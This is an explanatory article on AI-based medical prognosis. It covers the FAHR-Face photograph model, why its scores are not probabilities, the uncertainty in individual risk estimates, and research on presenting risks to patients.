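# Personalised medical prognosis from AI: how clinicians should present risk estimates to patients, and who answers for them

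## How a model produces a prognosis for one patient

A prognosis is a forecast of how a patient's illness will go, such as whether a cancer will return or how likely a person with heart failure is to die within a year. A diagnosis identifies the illness the patient has now. A biopsy or scan can often confirm a diagnosis within days, but it takes a year to check a one-year prognosis.

AI systems can use photographs of the face for diagnosis or prognosis. In 2020, a team from Fuwai Hospital and Tsinghua University in Beijing tested a system that detects coronary heart disease from such photographs, according to *看面相断生死，AI居然真做到了？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. FAHR-Face, which a Boston hospital group published in October 2026, uses similar photographs to rank cancer patients by how soon they are likely to die.

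Doctors have often kept their prognoses to themselves. The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer specialists, reported in 2021 that 71% of patients with advanced cancer in one study wanted their doctor to tell them how long they had left, but only 18% said their oncologist had given them an estimate. When a model produces an estimate for every patient on a clinic list, doctors find it harder to avoid deciding whether to share it.

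That choice can have legal consequences. A clinician may be liable for negligence if they harm a patient by falling below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances. Informed consent is a patient's agreement to treatment after a clinician has told them what they need to know to decide. Information is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would attach significance to it in deciding, and courts have had to consider whether a patient's life expectancy is material.

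### How well doctors do unaided

Clinicians who forecast survival by judgement alone usually ask one of three questions, according to *Case report*, an article on survival prediction. How long will this patient live? Would I be surprised if they died by a certain date? What is the probability that they will still be alive on that date?

Doctors do not answer the first question very well. The ASCO Post cites a large review of patients with advanced cancer in which 61% of physicians estimated survival to within four weeks. This result is weaker than it sounds because the patients' median survival was 29 days. A doctor who predicted 28 days for every patient would have been within four weeks for everyone who died in the first eight weeks, which is more than half of them.

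The second question, known as the Surprise Question, has more evidence behind it. Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, pooled 56 groups of patients, 68,829 people in all, and found a sensitivity of 0.69. This means that for about 69 of every 100 patients who died within the period, the clinician had said beforehand that the death would not be a surprise. Sensitivity doesn't count false alarms, however, so a doctor who would not be surprised by any patient's death would score a perfect 1. Christopher Manz, an oncologist at Harvard Medical School, gave The ASCO Post a much lower figure for cancer doctors, saying that they correctly identify only 35% of the patients likely to die within six months.

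These errors affect treatment. A team that does not recognise that a patient is near the end of life may continue intensive care that cannot help, as *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life* points out, or may bring in palliative care too late. There is also no gold standard for predicting survival at the end of life, according to *Developing a Core Outcome Set for Prognostic Research in Palliative Cancer Care*.

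### How developers build and test a prediction model

A prediction model is a formula or trained AI system that uses facts about a patient to estimate a future outcome. Some models produce a risk estimate, which is the probability that a patient will have a particular outcome within a stated period, such as a 12% chance of dying within a year.

Developers begin with records of past patients whose outcomes they know. They choose a form for the model, which may be a weighted sum of age and a few blood results or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. They also choose a measure of error, called the loss. A computer then trains the model by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce the loss. If the loss penalises only mistakes in ranking patients by risk, the trained model can rank them very well without giving a correct probability for any of them.

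Many patients in survival records are still alive when data collection stops, so developers know only that each of them survived at least a certain number of months. Statisticians call these records censored, and survival methods use the partial information instead of discarding it.

A flexible enough model can fit its training patients almost perfectly by picking up chance patterns in that group. Developers therefore validate it by running it on patients not used in training and comparing its output with what happened. The easier method sets aside a random share of the original patients, who come from the same hospitals and years as the rest. External validation uses patients from elsewhere, and the model often performs worse on them.

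The models in use differ mainly in their inputs. Published calculators need only a few facts, which a doctor can type in or add up at the bedside. British general practitioners use one family of them, QRISK, to estimate a person's ten-year chance of a heart attack or stroke. Others are for patients in the last weeks of life. *Validation of Modified Objective Prognostic Score in Patients with Advanced Cancer* tested one such score in Taiwan and found a median survival of 26 days in the low-risk group and 10 days in the high-risk group. The Karnofsky scale, on which a clinician rates only how well the patient functions, separated the same patients into groups with medians of 20 and 11 days. *Case report* adds that clinicians do not routinely use such scores, which are not always accurate.

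Other models run inside a hospital's electronic records and need no manual data entry. At the University of Pennsylvania, Manz and colleagues tested one on 24,582 cancer patients in 2019. It used gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Shortly before a clinic visit, the model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. According to The ASCO Post, 45.2% of the patients in its high-risk group died within that time, compared with 3.1% in its low-risk group, so more than half of the high-risk patients were still alive after 180 days.

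Then there are models that work from images. Besides faces, researchers have used photographs of the retina and chest X-rays to forecast how long people will live. Most of these systems, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Remaining Lifespan Prediction from Images* (2025), build on the Cox model, a standard tool of survival statistics. It treats a patient's hazard, meaning the rate of death at a given moment among those still alive, as a baseline hazard shared by everyone, multiplied by a factor particular to the patient:

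hazard for this patient at time *t* = baseline hazard at time *t* × exp(score)

Training on the Cox loss fits only the score, which measures a patient's hazard relative to a baseline. A score higher by 0.7 means roughly double the hazard. Someone has to estimate the baseline hazard separately before the score can be converted into a probability of surviving to a particular date.

### Discrimination and calibration

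Researchers judge a prediction model on two properties, and a model can have either without the other. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. Calibration is how closely estimated risk matches observed risk in a group. For example, among patients given an estimate of 20%, about 20 in 100 should have the outcome.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 20 die within a year. Model A gives 80 of the patients a 5% risk of dying in that year and the other 20 an 80% risk. Four of the 80 die (5%), as do 16 of the 20 (80%), so the model is perfectly calibrated for this group.

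The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC. If every patient who died is paired with every patient who lived, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient who died had the higher estimate, with ties counted as half. With 20 deaths and 80 survivors, there are 1,600 pairs. Model A orders 16 × 76 = 1,216 of them correctly and 4 × 4 = 16 wrongly, and the other 368 are ties. Its AUROC is therefore (1,216 + 184) ÷ 1,600 = 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

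Model B divides the patients in exactly the same way but labels the groups 40% and 95%. Model C gives everybody 20%.

| Model | Estimate for the 80 patients (4 die) | Estimate for the 20 patients (16 die) | Deaths the estimates imply | Actual deaths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 80% | 20 | 20 | 0.875 |
| B | 40% | 95% | 51 | 20 | 0.875 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 20 | 20 | 0.5 |

A and B have the same AUROC, but a doctor using B would tell 80 people that they have a 40% chance of dying within the year, when the true rate among them is 5%. Model C's figure is correct for the group as a whole but useless for telling its members apart.

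Which fault matters depends on how the model is used. A palliative care team that can see only 20 patients this week needs only a good ranking, so B would serve it as well as A. A doctor who plans to give a patient a number needs good calibration. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. Anyone with outcomes for enough patients can relabel B's 40% as 5% and its 95% as 80%, then check the new labels on fresh patients, whereas relabelling would not fix C's ranking.

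Even A's 80% describes a group of 20 people, four of whom live. Statisticians call the group of similar patients behind an individual's estimate the reference class. It is uncertain how firmly the figure for the class applies to one member, and calibration does not fully measure that uncertainty.

### FAHR-Face, from photograph to score

The FAHR-Face paper appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 19 October 2026. The researchers work mainly at Mass General Brigham, a Harvard-affiliated hospital network. Haugg, Lee and colleagues (2025) had described the method 16 months earlier in a preprint, *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)*.

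The first stage of training, called pretraining, used 40.6 million photographs of about 2 million people, with no medical information attached. The software divided each picture into 49 square patches and hid three quarters of them, and training adjusted the network until it could fill in the missing patches from the visible ones. This gives the network a compact numerical description of faces, which researchers can then adapt to a medical task with far fewer pictures.

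The researchers trained the survival model on about 34,000 photographs of patients who had received radiotherapy, nearly all for cancer, at Harvard-affiliated hospitals. The loss function compared patients in pairs. If one patient died two months after the photograph and another was known to be alive at 14 months, the loss was high unless the network gave the first patient the higher score. If the second patient was last known to be alive at one month, it was unclear who had lived longer, so the pair was excluded. This procedure trains the network to rank patients, not to estimate a probability or a date of death.

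Haugg and colleagues measured the ranking with the C-index, the share of usable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. It extends the AUROC to survival times. The survival model reached 0.72 on the test patients, compared with 0.66 for the same network without pretraining, so pretraining on the 40 million ordinary faces helped somewhat. Across subgroups of age, sex, race and diagnosis, the C-index ranged from 0.53, barely better than chance, to 0.88.

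*AI analyzes a single photo to predict cancer patients' risk of death* (Rice, 2026) reports a test on 3,820 patients whose photographs the researchers had kept out of the training. Scores ran from 0 to 1. Of the 122 patients who scored between 0.9 and 1, 64 (52.5%) died within 90 days, compared with 20 (2.1%) of the 975 who scored between 0 and 0.1. That is a wide separation to get from a photograph, but the other 2,723 patients, about 71%, scored between 0.1 and 0.9.

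For external validation, the researchers ran the model on 4,892 patients from a radiotherapy clinic in Maastricht, the Netherlands. Higher scores were again associated with earlier death, but less strongly. In the preprint, each 0.1 increase in score was associated with a hazard of death about 17% higher in the American test group and about 9% higher in Maastricht, after adjustment for other factors. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Dutch group excluded patients with metastatic disease and the researchers adjusted for fewer factors there.

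### Why 0.95 is not a 95% chance of death

The model's score is not a probability of death, although it runs from 0 to 1 and a patient told "0.95" would very likely take it for one. If it were a probability, the 122 highest-scoring patients should have included about 110 deaths, even at 0.9 each, but 64 died within 90 days. More would die over a longer period, but the score doesn't specify a period, and the researchers applied the 90-day limit only afterwards, when they counted deaths.

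The range from 0 to 1 is itself a matter of convenience. The network's raw output can be any number. In the preprint, Haugg and colleagues squeezed it into the range separately for each group of patients:

score = (raw output − lowest in the group) ÷ (highest in the group − lowest in the group)

The patient with the highest raw output in the group always scores 1, however ill or well that patient is. In an invented example, a patient with a raw output of 2.75 in a group whose outputs run from −2 to 3 scores 4.75 ÷ 5 = 0.95. If the same patient, with the same photograph and unchanged health, is placed in a group whose outputs run from −2 to 5.6, the score falls to 4.75 ÷ 7.6, or about 0.63.

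Something similar may have happened between the two real groups. The median score was 0.244 among American patients with non-metastatic cancer and 0.427 among those with metastatic cancer. In Maastricht, where the researchers excluded patients with metastatic disease, the median was 0.4. Other differences between the patients or the cameras may also have contributed, but separate rescaling alone makes it unsafe to read one hospital's score on another's scale.

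A calibration check would have shown any mismatch between scores and death rates, but the preprint lists no measure of calibration. It lists the C-index, AUROCs at four time points, survival curves and Cox models. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study testing an AI tool using a face photograph*, Miroslaw Bober, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, said of the published paper that the tool ranks patients by relative risk within a group, and that nobody has validated its scores as individual survival probabilities.

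A doctor could truthfully tell a patient who scored 0.95 something like, "Among past radiotherapy patients at these hospitals, 122 had scores in the same range as yours. Ninety days after the photograph, 64 of them had died and 58 were alive." With only 122 people, chance alone leaves the underlying rate uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 61%, so the evidence supports no estimate more precise than "about half."

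Even that sentence holds only if the doctor puts the new photograph on the original American scale, rather than rescaling it among this month's patients, and if the patient resembles the test group, which was about 88% white. Most importantly, the reference class is based only on a photograph and leaves out everything else the doctor knows. In the preprint's test group, patients with brain metastases died at about 35 times the rate of patients with breast cancer. A woman with early breast cancer and a score of 0.95 may have little in common with those 122 people besides the score, and her doctor would have good reason to trust the cancer's stage over the photograph.

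The photograph can vary too. The researchers built an age model, which estimates how old a person looks, and tested it on pairs of photographs of the same person. *AI facial health recognition tools help physicians assess age and survival risk* (2026), Mass General Brigham's own announcement, quotes Raymond Mak, a radiation oncologist and one of the study's leaders, on how consistent the age estimates were across lighting and expression. Bober says that smiling or a change of lighting altered them by around two years on average. The preprint's figures support both statements. Averaged across 200 people, smiling raised the estimates by only 0.8 years, because increases and decreases largely cancelled out. The typical change for one person, in either direction, was 2.2 years, which is the figure that matters for a patient. The preprint reports no such test of the survival model.

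### Whether the photograph adds to what the doctor knows

Even if somebody calibrated the scores, it would still be unclear whether they add anything to what doctors already see in their patients' faces. Medicine has had a name for the look of a dying person, the Hippocratic face, for over two thousand years. The survival model's output depended most on the area below the eyes and around the bridge of the nose, which Haugg and colleagues connect with that look. Bober objects that the study did not test whether the AI recognises anything a doctor would not.

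Patients who scored 0.75 or more died at 8.7 times the rate of those who scored below 0.25. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, race, type of cancer, the aim of the treatment and a few other factors in the medical record, the ratio fell to 3.2. Much of the information in the photograph-based score was therefore already in the record. A ratio of 3.2 is still large, but the adjustment left out the most obvious alternative to the score, a doctor's rating of the patient's general health and fitness (on the Karnofsky scale, for example), because the study did not measure it.

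*Predicting cancer survival from a single selfie?* (Schwitzer, 2026) reproduces remarks to the *Washington Post* by Suchi Saria, who directs a machine learning and healthcare laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. To determine what the facial model adds, Saria suggests making the best possible prediction from the information a clinician already has, then adding the model and measuring the improvement. Saria treats whether a better prediction improves anyone's care as a separate question.

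Mak, of Mass General Brigham, wants the tool to "support personalized treatment decisions rather than replace physician judgment". A little evidence in its favour comes from the group's earlier age model, FaceAge. In 2025 the researchers asked doctors and research staff to judge which of 100 patients in palliative treatment would be alive in six months. With FaceAge's output added, the AUROC of the predictions rose from 0.74 to 0.80, 虎嗅网 reports. This is close to the comparison Saria asks for, but the sample was small and the model was different. Bober called the FAHR-Face survival score "a promising proof of concept" that still needs testing against doctors' own judgement.

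## The ovarian tumour study: how uncertain one patient's estimate is

Even if the FAHR-Face scores were calibrated and one patient's score meant a 50% risk of dying within 90 days, another team using equally sound methods and a different hospital's photographs might give that patient 20%. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how large such differences can be. They trained 59,400 versions of a prediction model and used each to estimate risk for the same 100 patients.

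The models predicted whether a woman's ovarian tumour was malignant. This is diagnosis, not prognosis, but the lesson carries over because developers build both kinds of model in the same way and face the same choices. Barreñada and colleagues think the uncertainty may be greater for outcomes that are harder to predict. Their models had an average AUROC above 0.9, whereas FAHR-Face had a C-index of 0.72.

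In *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026) trained five models to predict which covid-19 patients at five Brazilian hospitals would die. Each model had an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.86. In the test group, all five were right about the same 66.5% of patients and wrong about the same 11.5%. For the remaining 22%, the prediction depended on which model the hospital used.

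### The reference class problem

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the underlying difficulty in 1949, in a passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes. To find the probability of a single event, one must first place it in a class of similar events, but the same event fits into many classes with different probabilities.

A hypothetical 74-year-old woman has heart failure and kidney disease. In her hospital's records, 20% of heart failure patients over 70 died within a year, as did 16% of women with heart failure and 35% of heart failure patients with kidney disease. She belongs to all three groups, and all three figures are correct.

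Counting only patients who match her in every respect would not solve this, because the only person who matches her completely is herself. Each added feature leaves fewer people to count, so developers have to stop somewhere, and a different stopping point gives a different risk. Barreñada and colleagues conclude that truly individual risks do not exist. Ralph Stern, a heart specialist at the University of Michigan, had argued much the same 15 years earlier. In *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010), he pointed out that valid models that use different risk factors can give one person very different risks.

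*A Unifying Perspective* argues that this is not really a problem, since people can choose a prediction method that is calibrated for the groups they care about. That works well for a hospital that knows which patients it wants to sort, but less well for the woman with heart failure, who may care about several groups and still want one answer.

### Chance and three kinds of ignorance

Even the best possible model would leave some uncertainty, because two patients with identical facts on record can have different outcomes. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, or chance. The rest is epistemic uncertainty, which exists because nobody knows what the best model is. Barreñada and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into three parts.

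Estimation uncertainty comes from training on a limited number of patients. Training on a different 400 patients from the same hospital would have produced a slightly different model. Larger samples reduce this uncertainty.

Model uncertainty arises because competent developers can make different choices, such as which type of model to use, which facts to include and whether to enter age as a number or as a few broad bands.

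Applicability uncertainty comes from differences between the training data and the clinic where doctors use the model. Hospitals measure the same thing in different ways and treat different mixes of patients, and both change over time. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) therefore argues that one successful external validation cannot show that a model will work elsewhere.

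### What the 59,400 models showed

The researchers started with 1,122 women who had surgery at the university hospitals in Leuven, Belgium, and set 100 aside as the test group. Their preferred model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a probability. It used six facts: the woman's age, the tumour's diameter, how much of it was solid, whether both ovaries had tumours, whether small growths inside the tumour had a blood supply, and the blood level of CA125, a protein doctors use as a marker for ovarian cancer.

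The researchers then varied the choices that another team might have made differently. They used 33 ways of building the model, six ways of defining the measurements and filling in missing ones, and training patients from three hospitals (in Leuven, Malmö and Rome), which gave 594 combinations. For each combination, they trained models on 100 random samples of 400 patients, 100 of 2,000 and 100 of 10,000, making 59,400 models at each sample size. Since no hospital had 10,000 patients, they generated artificial records that mimicked the real ones.

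Each woman in the test group therefore had 59,400 estimates for each sample size. The 95% range is the distance between the highest and lowest estimates left after discarding the top and bottom 2.5%. The researchers also counted how many models disagreed with the majority about whether a woman's risk reached 10%, a common threshold for action when doctors suspect ovarian cancer.

| Training patients per model | Mean 95% range, estimation uncertainty only | Mean 95% range, all sources | Models against the majority, estimation uncertainty only | Models against the majority, all sources |
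|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

With 10,000 training patients, models that differed only in their training sample gave the average woman risk estimates within about 4 percentage points of each other. When the models were also built in different ways, her estimates spanned 39 points, for example from 20% to 59%. One woman's estimates spanned almost the whole scale from 0% to 100%. The average AUROC stayed between 0.92 and 0.93 throughout, so it did not reflect this disagreement.

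The 0.39 may overstate the uncertainty, because not all of these models were good. At that sample size their AUROCs ran from 0.83 to 0.98, and some were badly calibrated. One reason is that 50% of the tumours in the Rome data were malignant but only 23% of those in the Malmö data, so a model from either city would need adjusting before anyone used it in Leuven. A third of the recipes also filled in missing CA125 values according to whether the tumour had turned out to be malignant, which no doctor can do for a new patient. In a stricter comparison of the 27 logistic regressions that differed only in modelling choices, the mean range was 0.11, still nearly three times the 0.04 from sampling. But all 59,400 models used the same six facts, and real teams often choose different ones, which would widen the range.

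The decisions varied less between models than the risk estimates did. A woman whose estimates run from 40% to 80% is above the 10% threshold in every model, so the spread makes no difference to her referral. This is less reassuring in prognosis, where the patient may be told the number itself. A 40% chance of dying within a year is very different news from an 80% chance, even if the treatment is the same.

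### One patient and two equally good models

Two models can be equally good and still disagree about a patient. For example, in a hypothetical clinic that sees 1,000 women with ovarian tumours, model A bases its estimates only on whether the tumour has solid parts, and model B only on whether CA125 is raised.

| Solid parts | Raised CA125 | Women | Malignant tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 600 | 16 |
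| Yes | No | 100 | 12 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 12 |
| Yes | Yes | 200 | 78 |

Of the 300 women whose tumours have solid parts, 90 have cancer, so model A gives each of them a 30% risk. Of the other 700, 28 have cancer, so it gives each of them a 4% risk. The counts for CA125 happen to be the same, so model B also gives 300 women a 30% risk and 700 women a 4% risk. Both models are perfectly calibrated in this clinic, and both have an AUROC of 0.76. With either model, a 10% threshold would send 300 women to a cancer surgeon, including 90 of the 118 who have cancer.

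A woman might have a tumour with solid parts but a normal CA125. Her doctor would refer her if using model A, which estimates her risk at 30%, but not if using model B, which estimates it at 4%. Each figure is the true cancer rate in a group she belongs to, so neither is a mistake. Of the 100 women who match her on both features, 12 have cancer, which puts her just over the referral threshold, but taking a third feature into account could move her below it.

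Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, found a real example among 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, where the threshold was 2%. Three models with an AUROC of 0.84 put one patient's risk at 2.8%, 1.2% and 1.1%, while two models with slightly lower AUROCs put it at 0% and 10%. However, the model that gave 2.8% put every patient in the study above 2%, so it was useless at that threshold despite its AUROC. *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy* made a fairer comparison and found that even models with equal clinical usefulness may give the same patient very different risks.

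Models can give conflicting predictions even when their developers made all the same choices. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained neural networks on medical images in batches of 50. The networks in a batch differed only in the random starting values of part of each network. In nearly every case, statistical tests found no significant difference in their accuracy. Yet they gave conflicting diagnoses for between 1.2% and 50% of the images, depending on the task and the type of network.

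### Whether a model can still help

Barreñada and colleagues think a model that improves decisions across a population is worth using, even if another equally useful model would lead to different decisions for some of the same patients.

Their own results only partly support this reply. At a 10% threshold, missing one cancer counts as much as nine needless referrals. The researchers scored each model on a scale where 0 meant no better than referring everybody in the test group and 1 meant perfect decisions. The median score for models trained on 10,000 patients was 0.18. Because 51 of the 100 women had benign tumours, that score is equivalent to avoiding about nine needless referrals without missing a cancer. The worst model scored −1.5, which is equivalent to missing eight or nine cancers without avoiding any needless referrals. The reply therefore holds for a model that has proved useful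 among the patients it will serve, and a high AUROC is not enough to show that.

Stern raises a different objection in a comment on Hypothesis, a service for annotating web pages. Quoting Barreñada and colleagues' reply, Stern accepts that models can guide policy, such as which groups to offer extra screening, but thinks the disagreement between models "should preclude their use for individual risk estimation", and so for counselling patients.

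Stern is right that a benefit to the population does not make any one patient's number correct. But the patient still has to make a decision, and a doctor who estimates the risk without a model also relies on a reference class, the patients that doctor remembers. Giving up the model would leave the same problem and make it harder to see.

Accepting two conflicting models as they are is also too hasty. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) notes that although one person's probability cannot be measured from data, the average outcome in a large enough group can. The patients about whom two models disagree are such a group. In the invented clinic, model A predicts 30 cancers among the 100 women with solid parts and normal CA125, and model B predicts 4. The actual number is 12, so both models are wrong about these women. A clinic that used both features would refer 400 women and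 find 102 cancers. It would find 12 more cancers than either model alone and make 88 more needless referrals, which is worthwhile if finding one cancer justifies up to nine needless referrals.

This method stops working when the group becomes too small for a meaningful count. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest using several models together and passing a case to a human expert when the models disagree too much. This catches unstable predictions, but it would not have helped the 11.5% of covid-19 patients for whom all five models were wrong.

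### Putting a margin on the estimate

Most models give a single risk estimate without showing how uncertain it is. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, recommend that developers always quantify this uncertainty, but they do not think doctors should share it with every patient.

The most general method is bootstrapping. Given 500 patient records, a computer draws 500 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It trains a new model on this sample, then repeats this a thousand times or more. Each model then produces an estimate for the new patient, and the middle 95% of the estimates form an uncertainty interval.

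Riley and colleagues examined the uncertainty in individual estimates from models that predict the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. A model trained on 500 patients, of whom 35 had died, gave one person a risk of 24% with an interval from about 8% to 58%, which is too wide to be of much use to a doctor. By contrast, a published calculator for head injuries gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The risk is high anywhere in that interval, so the uncertainty may not change what anyone does.

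Checking a model's calibration does not reveal how uncertain its estimate for one patient is. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* describes models trained on 456 patients whose calibration looked quite stable, although their estimates for some individuals ranged from about 0 to 1.

Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, turn the same bootstrap results into a number of patients. If a doctor simply counted the deaths among *N* patients exactly like this one, the proportion who died would vary from sample to sample with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N*, where *p* is the risk. The effective sample size is the *N* that would make this count as variable as the model's estimate:

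effective sample size = *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ variance of the model's estimate

For a patient with a 20% risk, the top of the fraction is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the bootstrapped estimates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, their variance is 0.04² = 0.0016, and the estimate is as precise as one based on counting outcomes in 100 similar patients. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the equivalent number is only four.

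Thomassen and colleagues trained five types of model on 23,034 American heart attack patients to predict death within 30 days. When they tested the models on patients from other countries, the models ranked those patients by risk about equally well, with C-indexes of 0.82 or 0.83. But the median effective sample size was 2,532 patients for logistic regression, 193 for a neural network and 4 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Barreñada and colleagues suggest that a model might give no estimate when the effective sample size is below 10. Under that rule, at least three quarters of the patients would get no estimate from this random forest.

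The researchers ran the random forest on its default settings, so the figure of 4 does not show that random forests in general perform this badly. A large figure does not prove that an estimate is right either, because the calculation assumes that the model is correct. Logistic regression gets its high figures partly by assuming that a risk factor works in much the same way in everyone, so data from many quite different patients contribute to one patient's estimate. For some patients at very low risk, the effective sample size was larger than the entire dataset.

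A more serious limitation of both bootstrap intervals and effective sample sizes is that they mainly capture estimation uncertainty, because they come from repeating one modelling method on one set of records. In the ovarian study, estimation uncertainty was the 0.04, not the 0.39. A narrow interval means that more patients of the same kind would not have changed the estimate much, but a different team might still have produced a very different one.

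### What "personalised" can mean

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, surveys the many meanings that statisticians and philosophers have given to one person's risk and finds that the idea remains "subtle and elusive". Dekkers and Mulder (2020), in *When will individuals meet their personalized probabilities?*, argue that perfect prediction for individuals will fail, partly because it assumes that individual risks exist.

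An estimate can be personalised by using more facts about the patient, so that it describes a narrower group. This is often an improvement, as it was for the woman whose risk became 12% once the clinic considered both her scan and her blood test. But the group still contains more than one person, and the phrase "patients like you" leaves out how the model defines likeness. *Effective sample size* (2023), which introduced the measure, proposed telling patients that a number is "effectively based on 55 patients like you". Thomassen and colleagues imagine a patient who hears something similar and asks whether any of those patients were women.

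Barreñada and colleagues conclude that the decision can be personalised even though the estimate is not. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a model estimates a man's risk of prostate cancer at 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. Given these figures, a man of 85 with several other illnesses might reasonably decide against a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 might worry about the 10% upper limit and ask for more tests.

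## The Making Numbers Meaningful review: how to state a risk so that patients understand it

A doctor with a well-calibrated estimate still has to put it into words, and the wording can make the same risk seem larger or smaller. Researchers have published hundreds of experiments on this. Jessica Ancker of Vanderbilt University, Brian Zikmund-Fisher of the University of Michigan, Natalie Benda of Columbia University and their colleagues gathered those published up to 2020 in a project called Making Numbers Meaningful. Its results on probabilities appeared in 2025.

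### What the review covered

The review includes 316 papers on communicating probabilities. In each, researchers gave patients or other members of the public the same health figures in at least two formats and compared the responses. It excludes studies of health professionals and studies with no numerical measurements.

The team counted findings rather than studies, because one study can answer several questions. For example, a study that compares three formats with one another on three outcomes yields nine findings, one for each pair of formats on each outcome (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025, *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*). The 316 papers yielded 1,119 findings (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025, *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*).

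The team sorted the findings by the task people were given. More than 680 findings concern reading one probability, such as the chance that a cancer will return. About 260 concern comparing two, such as the chance of dying with a treatment and without it. Most of the rest concern combining several, such as a drug's benefits and side effects, or following a risk over time. The team also sorted the findings by the outcome measured, because a format that helps people remember a number may not help them do arithmetic with it.

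Pairs of reviewers scored the credibility of each finding from 1 to 10. They called the evidence about an effect strong if at least two findings largely agreed and at least one had high credibility. "Strong" therefore describes how sure the reviewers were, and there can be strong evidence that an effect is small or absent.

The table shows the main results on how people react to a risk. The comparison of relative and absolute differences comes from *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025). The other results come from *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025). An icon array is a grid of small figures in which the coloured ones show how many people have the outcome.

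| Comparison | Effect | Evidence | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10%" or "10 out of 100" | Risk seems the same size | Strong | 6 |
| "1 in 10" instead of either | Risk seems larger | Strong | 22 |
| Full icon array instead of a number | Risk seems smaller | Strong | 12 |
| Full icon array added to "10 out of 100" | No change | Strong | 10 |
| Only the coloured figures instead of the full array | Risk seems larger | Strong | 10 |
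| Official terms such as "common" instead of numbers | Risk seems larger | Strong | 12 |
| "10% get the disease" instead of "90% do not" | Risk seems larger | Moderate | 10 |
| Relative instead of absolute difference | Treatment seems more effective | Strong | 2 |

There is no correct answer to how large a 10% risk should seem, so a format that makes a risk seem larger is not necessarily misleading. But a percentage, a count out of 100, and that count with an icon array leave people with much the same impression. A doctor who keeps to these three is less likely to accidentally sway a patient.

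### Percentages, counts and "1 in X"

A natural frequency is a risk stated as a count of people, such as 12 out of 100. (Ancker's team calls this a rate, and uses "natural frequency" only for problems that link several probabilities.)

The International Patient Decision Aids Standards (IPDAS) are guidance for people who write decision aids, the leaflets and websites that set out a patient's options. In their paper for the 2021 update, *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, Bonner, Trevena and colleagues accept either percentages or natural frequencies, provided that the writer says which group of people a percentage refers to. They give the example of a doctor who tells a patient that an antidepressant carries a "30–50% chance" of a sexual problem. The patient may think that 30% of her own sexual encounters will go wrong, when the doctor means that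 30 to 50 of every 100 people who take the drug have a problem.

*Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a 2024 review, is stricter, recommending counts out of 100 and ruling out percentages. The evidence on how large a risk seems favours neither format, and the six findings on which is easier to find or remember conflict. A better reason to choose counts is that they make arithmetic easier. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that people work out the difference between two risks more easily from counts out of 100 than from percentages or "1 in X". Counts also make it harder for the doctor to leave out which people the risk refers to, since a patient who hears "12 out of 100" may ask "100 what?"

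Clinicians should avoid stating risks as "1 in X". Sixteen of the 22 findings showed that this format makes a risk seem larger or more worrying, at least under some conditions. Bonner and colleagues describe the effect as small but consistent, and no more common among people who are poor with numbers. The format also makes risks harder to compare, because a smaller risk has a bigger number, as with 1 in 250 and 1 in 100. The evidence for this is weaker, and one good study found no difference.

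Prediction models can report a risk to many decimal places, but patients don't need them. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) describes a large experiment in which people remembered whole-number percentages best and did worse with each added decimal place. Extra digits also made the risk seem larger, and people trusted the figure most when it had no decimal places or one. The reviewers grade this evidence as weak because it comes from a single study.

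### Icon arrays

A full icon array for a 4% risk has four coloured figures and 96 plain ones. Without the plain figures, people have nothing to compare the four affected patients with, and the risk can seem larger. Five of the ten findings showed this effect and the other five showed no difference.

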